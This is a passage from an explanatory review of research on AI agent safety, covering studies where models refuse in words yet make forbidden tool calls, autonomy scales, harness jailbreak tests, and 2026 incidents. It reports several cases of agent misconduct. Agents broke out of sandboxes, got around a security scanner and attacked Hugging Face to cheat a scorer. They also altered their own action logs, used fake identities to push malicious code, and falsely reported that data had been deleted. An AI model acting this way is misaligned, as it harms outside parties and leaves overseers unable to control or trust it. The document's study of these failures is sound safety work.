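Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models for this mismatch. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast) and three were Chinese (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). They put each model in simulated workplaces in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. The model had four or five tools and received requests it should have refused, such as one for confidential patient records. Most requests used known methods for getting around refusals, but some were direct.

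A program compared every tool call with a list of forbidden actions. Cartagena and Teixeira counted a "GAP" case if the model attempted a forbidden call but its final message refused the request and revealed no private information. They also tested three versions of the general instructions: one was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use its tools.

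Even with the safety instructions, models refused in text but still attempted a forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. All six models did this at least occasionally. The share of text refusals that came with a forbidden call gives a better sense of how far one can trust a refusal. With the safety instructions, that share was 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 had the worst result when its instructions encouraged tool use, attempting a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in text, or 79.3%.

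A model that never refuses can't produce GAP cases, so the overall rate of forbidden calls matters more for safety. With neutral instructions, Claude attempted a forbidden call in 20% of runs, and the other models did so in 67–79%. The safety instructions reduced these rates to 5% for Claude and 27–62% for the others.

Claude's lead came mainly from not using its tools. It made no tool calls in 74% of the neutral runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs where a model used a tool, each of the six models attempted something forbidden at least three-quarters of the time. Not using tools is often the right response to a harmful request, but the result doesn't show that Claude was better at choosing safe actions once it had started to act.

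#### Did the models know what they were doing?

A GAP case may be less alarming than it sounds, because the model made its tool calls before it wrote its final message. It may have looked something up, realised the information was confidential, and then refused to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira can't always distinguish this from a model that acts while claiming not to. They argue that the call is a violation either way, because a real system would have carried out the query.

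When a model refuses after calling a tool, the harm depends on the kind of tool. The refusal limits the damage if the model has only read a record and keeps the contents to itself, but it comes too late if the model has already sent the record to someone. Some cases are also hard to explain as the model first complying and then refusing. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced sensitive details in its written reply with "[REDACTED]" but put the real details, such as social security numbers, in the tool call.

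Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models may produce words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the one for words. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they observed only the models' behavior.

### Comparing chat with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, also looked inside the models. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half harmless. The prompts came in matched sets of three. In the first version, the model could only chat. In the second, it had tools that could, for example, place a trade or change a student's grade. The third added jailbreak-style pressure. The researchers used 20 fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that skipped a required approval.

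Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat.

For example, Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, received 384 harmful requests in chat and refused about 289 of them. When Gupta and colleagues gave it tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289. Its conditioned divergence was therefore

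150 ÷ 289 ≈ 0.52,

or 52%. The measure leaves out the 95 or so requests that Qwen did not refuse in chat, so a model can't get a worse score simply because it refuses less often.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Conditioned divergence with tools | Conditioned divergence with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
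| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to act on a request it had refused. The published rates imply that Qwen made an unsafe call on about 59 of the 95 requests it hadn't refused, or 62%, which is not much higher than the 52% for requests it had refused. A refusal from Qwen in chat was therefore a weak guide to what it would do with tools. Llama's refusals were more informative, because it made unsafe calls on about 48% of the requests it hadn't refused and 23% of those it had.

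Command R's good score is partly misleading because, like Claude in the earlier experiment, it avoided many unsafe calls by making few calls of any kind. It used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Reminding the models to be safe reduced the divergence for all five. Gemma's fell from 25% with neutral instructions to 3%, and Llama's from 37% to 11%, but Qwen's was still 39%.

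#### What happened inside the models

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Gupta and colleagues recorded the activations just before each model replied in chat, and calculated the average difference between those for harmful requests and those for harmless ones. They could then measure how strongly any new prompt produced the same pattern. They treated this pattern as a refusal signal because earlier research had found that a difference of this kind controls refusal in chat models.

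The signal was weaker with tools than without them in every model except Llama. In all five models, unsafe calls were more likely when the signal was weaker. For a randomly chosen pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the signal was weaker in the unsafe run 76–86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

To test whether the signal affects unsafe calls or only predicts them, the researchers raised it to the level it had reached in chat and ran the models again. This prevented 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 34% of Command R's and 13% of Llama's. It also prevented 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few to begin with.

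Most of the prevented calls disappeared because the model stopped using a tool at all. At least 80% of the calls it still made were unsafe. In Mistral and Llama, raising the signal further removed nearly all unsafe calls, but also 87–90% of the calls on harmless requests.

The signal therefore seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts. It is also an imperfect measure of refusal. Qwen and Gemma refused more harmful chat requests after the researchers removed it, although one would expect them to refuse fewer. Monitoring the signal might help to catch unsafe tool calls, but adjusting it is too crude to be the main safeguard.

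#### Limits of the comparison

The study used five open-weight models because outsiders can't inspect the internals of models such as Claude and GPT. The five are also small compared with the leading commercial systems, so their rates may not apply to those systems. *Mind the GAP* found the same kind of mismatch in commercial models, which is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to small, open-weight models.

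The models wrote calls to simulated tools, but nothing carried them out, and the test ended without the model seeing a result. A real bank would require a login and run its own checks, which might block an unsafe call. A real task could also continue for many more steps, giving the model further chances to stop or do more damage.

The most important problem is that the prompts changed along with the tools. The chat versions didn't mention tools, while the others asked the model to use particular ones, so some of the divergence may come from the wording. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects, which would take a test that changes only one at a time. Cartagena and Teixeira avoided this problem by comparing a model's words and actions within the same run. They also found that naming the tools in a request made no significant difference to the rate of forbidden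 calls for five of their six models.

### Can refusal training carry over to tools?

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a more mixed picture than the two experiments, which might suggest that training a model to refuse in text has no effect on how it uses tools. The study examined a single decision, whether to fetch a web page, in seven small open-weight models. Every model received 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page, and had to decide whether to open the page without seeing its contents first.

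The models opened the page for between 8% and 90% of the harmful requests. When asked for a harmless summary of the same pages, they opened them at least 95% of the time, so the lower rates weren't due to trouble with the tool. When a model opened a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time.

Once a model had opened the page, its reply was harmful 74.5% of the time, on average across the seven models. The tool may not have caused all of that harm, because the models might have answered some of the requests from what they already knew. Mistral-7B often did so. It gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of the harmful requests but opened the page for only 7.8% of them. A test that counted only tool calls would have rated it the safest of the seven.

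Nawal and colleagues then tested which part of a request most affected a model's decision to use a tool. They took 147 requests that could be divided into a topic, a requested action and a level of detail, and replaced one of these parts with something neutral. Changing the action made the largest difference, 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the level of detail. A filter that blocks certain topics may therefore miss much of what influences the decision. But the changes sometimes made a request less natural as well as less harmful, so the 19 points may not be due to harmfulness alone.

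Finally, they trained each model further on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls in either set. This reduced how often three of the seven models opened pages for harmful requests, by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and those three still opened pages for at least 95% of the harmless requests. The other four gave no clear evidence that training on written refusals carried over usefully to tool use. One opened pages for harmless requests less often, two stopped opening pages for them, and one produced the same tool-call text over and over.

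The researchers trained each model only once, so another training run could give different results. They also left out tools that send messages, make payments or run code. Still, their results show that refusals learned in text can carry over to tool use. Developers can't assume that this has happened, so they need to test the tool calls directly.

#### Checking the call outside the model

A harness can check a tool call before carrying it out, whatever the model has written. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed private details from the results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points. But fewer attempts ended with private information in the model's reply. With neutral instructions, the share of runs in which this happened fell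 for all six models, by between 6 percentage points (Claude) and 31 (GLM).

This kind of check works only if someone has written a rule for the harmful action. It also judged each call separately. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that a model could request a list of patients and then a list of medications, both allowed, and combine them to infer something about a patient that it was not allowed to look up.

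## What does acting without supervision add?

More autonomy gives people fewer chances to stop an agent, though it gives the agent no new skill or tool. Like the software check that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, a person who approves an agent's actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several of them. But a person who has stopped approving them may not learn of a problem until the work is finished.

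Agents caused several serious incidents in 2026 while working for hours or days without supervision. They often also had broad access and weakened safeguards, and some were attempting tasks that had no solution. Any conclusion about autonomy drawn from these incidents has to account for those other conditions.

### Five roles for the user

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts five levels, based on the role left to the user, from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

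| Level | User's role | Who does what | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | Control every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes |
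| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or needs permission | Approve or reject the actions it asks about |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

The tenant who left her assistant to deal with the landlord was an observer. At level 4, the assistant would have stopped to ask before it accepted the settlement. At level 3, it would also have asked how much money she wanted before it wrote to anyone. The model, the tools and the email account could be the same in all three cases.

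As the level of autonomy rises, the user also sees less of the work. A collaborator watches it develop, while an approver sees mainly what the agent brings to her. This weakens approval as a safeguard. Feng and colleagues warn that a bored user may approve requests without reading them, and that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are serious enough to ask about. An agent with aims of its own could also gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

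An observer can't prevent any particular action. The off-switch helps only if she notices the problem before the damage is done, and she needs an accurate log to notice it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability and tool access. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised, while one with a web browser and a code interpreter has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action.

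In practice, autonomy is not fully separate from capability, because an agent that keeps getting stuck will need its user's help whatever the developer intended. Feng and colleagues propose a test that has the same problem. It starts an agent on a task alone, adds human help until the agent succeeds, and sets the autonomy level by how much help the agent needed. A very capable agent would therefore score as level 5 even if its developer planned to make it ask permission for everything.

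### How small risks add up

Suppose that each step an agent takes has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and that nobody checks its work. The chance of at least one harmful step in 500 is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or 39%. Now suppose that a reviewer looks at every step and catches nine out of ten harmful ones. The chance that a given step is harmful and gets past her is 0.01%, so over the whole task it is

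1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or 5%.

| Steps | Chance of a harmful step, unchecked | Chance that one gets past the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 18% |

A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to its user. If a reviewer had to approve 500 calls and spent 20 seconds on each, this would take nearly three hours. Few people would read the last request as carefully as the first, so the reviewer's success rate would probably fall during the task.

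The calculation also assumes that each step has the same chance of being harmful whatever happened before it, which can make the result too high. If one task in 1,000 makes an agent do harm at every step and the rest lead to none, the average risk per step is still 0.1%, but only 0.1% of tasks go wrong, rather than the calculated 39%.

The result can also be too low, because one mistake, such as the tenant's wrong legal deadline, may lead to others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, although further training helped. A risk per step measured on short tasks could therefore understate the risk on long ones.

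A reviewer's mistakes are also correlated. If she doesn't recognise a certain kind of harmful action, she will probably miss it every time. In some cases no single step looks harmful, so she could apply her standards correctly to each one and still approve a harmful result.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete on its own. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

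These measurements have reached the limit of METR's current tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. A correction in March 2026 had reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave a model alone for 16 hours. The hours are those a person would need, and the model still fails half of the time. If its chance of failing stayed constant throughout a task, it would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about

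960 minutes × (ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5) ≈ 14 minutes.

Most failed attempts may be harmless, producing only a program that doesn't work, while an agent can complete its task and still do something unacceptable on the way. The time horizon measures capability, so it indicates how much work people might be tempted to delegate, but not how often an agent will misbehave while doing it.

### What unsupervised agents did in 2026

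#### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a February experiment that gave six agents extremely broad access. The researchers set up the agents with OpenClaw, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own isolated virtual machine, with email, a chat service and a memory. The agents could run any command, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them fail.

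They found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a social security number when someone asked for it directly, but later sent the whole email that contained it.

In another case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its email account instead. She agreed, then agreed again when it asked her to confirm. The reset cut the agent off from its owner's mail. The agent reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

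The human who approved that action twice was not the agent's owner. Feng and colleagues' scale describes how involved a user is, but not whether the agent can tell its user from anyone else who writes to it. More frequent requests for approval would have helped here only if the agent had sent them to its owner.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures occur, because one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. They also recorded attacks that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help with forged emails. The software was at an early stage, and its features for scheduled work often broke.

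The experiment is weaker evidence about autonomy than its title suggests, because humans prompted most of the agents' actions. The agents could wake every 30 minutes to look for work, but they rarely used this to pursue a goal. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when the researchers had told them to act on their own. They also had far more access than their level of judgement justified. Shapira and colleagues place them at the third of six levels on another scale. To reach the fourth, an agent must recognise when a task is beyond its competence and hand it over to a human.

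#### OpenAI's long-running model

In July, OpenAI described problems with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about distances between points. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring, and a sandbox restricted its access to outside systems.

During one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posting its results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting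 entries credited it.

Conflicting instructions could explain why the model tried to publish on GitHub, but not why it broke through a barrier to do so. Earlier models had met the same kind of restriction and stopped. But the new model differed from them in both its training and how long it could work, so the comparison doesn't isolate autonomy. Its greater persistence is a change in propensity, and finding the weakness in the barrier also took skill.

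In another case, the model tried to get private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way around the scanner and wrote in its comments that this was the purpose. OpenAI concluded that steps that each look acceptable can still lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of one action at a time, and can stop the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no figures. It rated all the missed actions as low severity. One was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems to depend partly on luck.

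#### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began with a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. On 7 July, the company started launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit known software weaknesses. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained private code and database records.

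Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deliberately switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. The investigators did not test whether these filters would have prevented the attack, but they think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

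OpenAI instructed each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail the test. Following this instruction was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs in the benchmark. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used a shared software repository to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents' main aim was to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, and hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI was not using that check. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment but described it as useful to the group.

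Autonomy made two faults more dangerous: the impossible tasks in the benchmark and the shared repository, which weakened the agents' isolation. An agent working with a person could have reported that its task was impossible, and the person could have ended the attempt. These agents had large budgets and no one to report to, so many kept working for days.

The incident also shows how badly the assumption that agents' errors are independent can fail. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched ever used the message board, but of the 533 active there around the time of the attack, more than 90% took part in it. One agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did next.

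A person watching the logs might not have seen everything either. Agents developed a way to make the record of an action differ from what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such alterations. The investigators found only obvious, small-scale tests, but they could not rule out that they had missed less obvious ones.

METR's account has other limits. The transcripts were too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of them. They caught it making mistakes and cannot rule out that it deliberately deceived them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

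#### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but notes that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding, and stopping it depended on people being vigilant.

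AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear from earlier models that such instructions were necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But the mistake can't fully explain the behavior, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

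The results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

All seven models worked without step-by-step approval, so autonomy alone can't explain why Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. A difference in skill or propensity is a more likely explanation, although the faulty prompts may not have affected every model equally. Mythos 5's actions were also clustered. If the 17 had fallen at random among its 43 runs, about 14 runs would have contained at least one, but only nine did. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent.

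Lack of supervision mainly affected how long the activity lasted. It began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not flag it until 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or resist being stopped. AISI says it doesn't know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

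#### Later disclosures

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI announced four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

On 18 November, OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, but is uncertain. If that is right, a safety measure caused the problem, and working unsupervised only allowed it to appear.

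For most incidents, outsiders can't judge the cause. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, compiled the list. Only 24% of the reports fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. The typical company took 70 days to disclose an incident. The list can't show how common such incidents are, because nobody knows how many agent runs ended without one or how many incidents remain secret.

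### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that developers should stop short of full autonomy, because the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They favour partly autonomous systems that keep a person in charge. They wrote the paper at Hugging Face more than a year before the attack on the company.

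The effect of a ban on fully autonomous agents would depend on the definition of "fully autonomous." Mitchell and colleagues apply the term to systems that can write and run new code beyond limits that a developer set in advance. Many programming agents already come close to this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, defines full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control, and states that no such agents are in operation yet. A ban based on the survey's definition would affect nothing that exists today, while one based on Mitchell and colleagues' definition might affect products that many programmers use.

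Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees the 2026 incidents as a warning about more powerful systems. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. According to the same article, a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

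The July incidents fit only part of that definition. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of the alarm, and Hugging Face locked the remaining attackers out on 13 July. People could act once they knew what was happening, but they were much slower to find out. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July. Being able to intervene is somewhat reassuring about current agents, but less so about future ones that might be better at avoiding notice.

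#### What a ban would give up

Most delegated work is much less dangerous than a cybersecurity test. Someone who wants an agent to sort 5,000 photographs gains very little from approving each one, and the worst mistakes are easy to undo. The persistence that led OpenAI's model to break out of its sandbox also let it work on a difficult mathematical problem for so long.

Human involvement can even make the result worse. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user whose corrections may introduce errors because the information is too complex for her to understand. They accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but think careful development may be justified if people would only get in the way, or if a closed environment prevents the agent's actions from affecting the outside world. The second condition is hard to meet, since both OpenAI's long-running model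 and its ExploitGym agents got past barriers that the company had expected to hold.

#### AI that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, and his colleagues propose a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

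The proposal resembles the oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined in 2012, but Bengio and colleagues want to remove the system's goals as well as its ability to act. No one has yet shown that this is possible in a system as capable as the best agents.

Other people could turn a non-agentic system into an agent. A program could repeatedly prompt it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and report the result back to it. The non-agentic design would protect people who wanted to keep it that way, but it would not prevent someone else from adding this loop.

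The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that useful tools are under constant economic pressure to become agents. A system that waits for a person to read and approve its advice is slower than one that acts at once, so a company that keeps people involved may lose business to one that doesn't. Branwen also argues that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which information to gather and which calculations to make.

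Chatbots have turned into agents, which broadly supports his argument. But the pressure to build agents differs from the pressure to let them work unsupervised. An agent can choose its own searches and calculations and still need permission to send an email, so most of the gain in intelligence doesn't require level 5. The economic argument is also weaker where a single mistake is expensive, because the mistake may cost a company more than it saves by spending less time on approvals.

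#### Matching supervision to the stakes

Developers can vary supervision with the stakes, rather than ban autonomy or allow it fully. Feng and colleagues suggest level 1 for work where mistakes are serious and expertise matters, and level 4 for large numbers of minor decisions. One agent can also work at different levels for different actions. The tenant's assistant could collect quotes from plumbers without asking, show her each letter to the landlord, and leave the settlement to her. A fixed rule in the harness could require her approval for a settlement, so she wouldn't have to rely on the agent to recognise that the decision was important.

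Since the attack on Hugging Face, several US banks have restricted the agents they build for their own use, according to *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a November Reuters report published by Business Standard. The restrictions are precautionary, since all the major banks still use agents and none has so far had an incident of this kind. Some banks now limit how long an agent can work, which reduces the number of unchecked steps. They have also reduced the systems and credentials that agents can access, so a harmful step should do less damage.

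Each bank also needs to record what an agent did and whether a person approved it. Business Standard's unnamed sources say banks are keeping those records, along with passwords, where the agents can't reach them. This looks like a sensible precaution after the altered transcripts at OpenAI, because a supervisor who reads the log afterwards has little other evidence of what the agent did.

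## How can a test isolate the effect of one addition?

The incidents of 2026 can't show how much autonomy contributed to them, because too many other conditions were also unusual. A controlled test changes one condition and keeps the others the same. This is hard to do with a chatbot, because adding a tool or a memory also changes the text the model reads, how often the software calls it, and sometimes what counts as a harmful result.

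### The paired design

The simplest controlled test gives the same model the same requests twice, once with the addition and once without it. This paired design matters because some requests are much easier to refuse than others. If the chatbot received blatant requests and the agent received subtle ones, the agent would look worse even if the addition had no effect.

Lee and colleagues express the result as a change in attack success rate:

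change in attack success rate = rate with the harness − rate without it.

In one experiment, GPT-5.2 on its own gave harmful help with 2% of the requests when asked directly. Inside a harness called ChemToolAgent, it gave harmful help with 20%, a change of 18 percentage points. A negative change would mean the harness had made the model safer.

Subtracting one attack success rate from the other can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a harness makes a model help with ten requests it used to refuse, and refuse ten it used to help with. The change in attack success rate would be zero, although the harness had altered 20 answers. Conditioned divergence, the measure that Gupta and colleagues used for tools, would count only the first ten. Publishing the number of changes in each direction would be more informative than either measure alone.

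### Five harnesses for scientific research

Lee and colleagues tested five scientific harnesses with four OpenAI models and 50 harmful chemistry requests. They put the requests to each model directly, in two fixed rewordings, and through an adaptive attack, an automated process that keeps revising a request in response to the model's replies. Three automated judges, all running on GPT-5.5, decided whether a reply was harmful. The adaptive attack had these success rates:

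| Model | No harness | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | STELLA | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36% | 76% | 76% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 60% | 60% | 56% | 54% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 66% | 42% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 24% | 26% | 28% | 30% | 8% |

GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%, while GPT-6-Luna's rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. Some combinations became safer, such as GPT-5.2 with CACTUS, whose rate fell from 56% to 36%. The results for direct requests varied just as much. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72%, while STELLA didn't raise the rate of any of the four models. A company therefore can't apply a general "effect of a harness" to its own product.

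The 2% baseline for GPT-5.5 may be too low. One of the fixed rewordings got harmful help from the same model, without a harness, on 26% of the requests. An adaptive attack should do at least as well, so the one used here was probably weak against the bare model. Compared with 26%, the 38–60% with harnesses is still an increase, but a much smaller one. For GPT-6-Luna the equivalent figure is 16%, which is higher than its rate under the adaptive attack with DrugAgent.

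The attack also weakens the pairing, because it adapts to each version's replies. Both versions of a model start with the same request, but the later messages differ. This is realistic, since a human attacker would adapt too, but part of the measured change may come from the attack working better on one version than on the other. Lee and colleagues ran the attack only once for each system because of the cost, and with 50 requests, one different outcome changes the rate by two percentage points.

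The measured effect of an addition also depends on how researchers count successes. For the direct requests and fixed rewordings, Lee and colleagues took three replies to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. By that rule, DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate on direct requests by 70 points. Averaging the three replies gives an increase of 48.7 points. In one case, STELLA with GPT-5.6-Luna, the rate rises by four points under the first method and falls by four under the second. Counting any harmful reply suits an attacker who can try again, while averaging is closer to what one request would produce.

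### Taking a harness apart

A paired test of a whole harness shows that something in it changed the model's behaviour, but not which component did. An ablation removes one component and repeats the test. Lee and colleagues did this with two of their harnesses under the adaptive attack.

| Configuration | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 2% | 2% |
| STELLA, complete | 54% | 30% |
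| STELLA without external tools | 52% | 28% |
| STELLA without memory | 56% | 34% |
| Biomni, complete | 56% | 28% |
| Biomni without tools | 60% | 22% |

Disabling tools or memory changed the rate by one to three requests out of 50, and sometimes raised it. Most of the increase remained with either one disabled. The rest of the wrapper, including its instructions and repeated calls to the model, seems to have mattered more.

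Lee and colleagues caution that these ablations do not isolate the components. STELLA uses its code interpreter to produce its final answer, so they had to leave that tool on when they disabled the external ones. Removing a part can also break the workflow, and repairing it changes the system again. The result gives good reason to doubt that tools or memory explain the increase, but it doesn't identify the cause.

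#### Building an agent up from a chatbot

In an earlier study, *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025), Chiang, Lee and colleagues mostly worked in the opposite direction. They started with GPT-4o as a plain chatbot and added the parts of a web-browsing agent one at a time. They ran each of ten harmful requests three times. The plain chatbot refused every time, while the finished agent went ahead without any refusal in 46.6% of runs.

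They examined three factors:

- **The user's goal.** The agent's software rephrases what the user wants and places it in the system prompt, the part of the input that normally holds the developer's instructions.
- **The way the model acts.** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions, either planning them all at the start or deciding on one step at a time.
- **The record of events.** The model sees what it has done so far and what is on the current web page.

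| System | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% |
| With the goal also in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| With step-by-step actions as well | 73.3% |
| With the record of events as well (the complete agent) | 53.3% |

The order of the additions affects what each one appears to do. When Chiang and colleagues gave the chatbot a list of actions without putting the goal in the system prompt, it still refused everything. With the goal in the system prompt, step-by-step actions reduced clear refusals by 20 points, and planning everything in advance reduced them by 10. The effect of the action list therefore can't be described by a single number. A full test of three parts would cover all eight combinations of parts present and absent.

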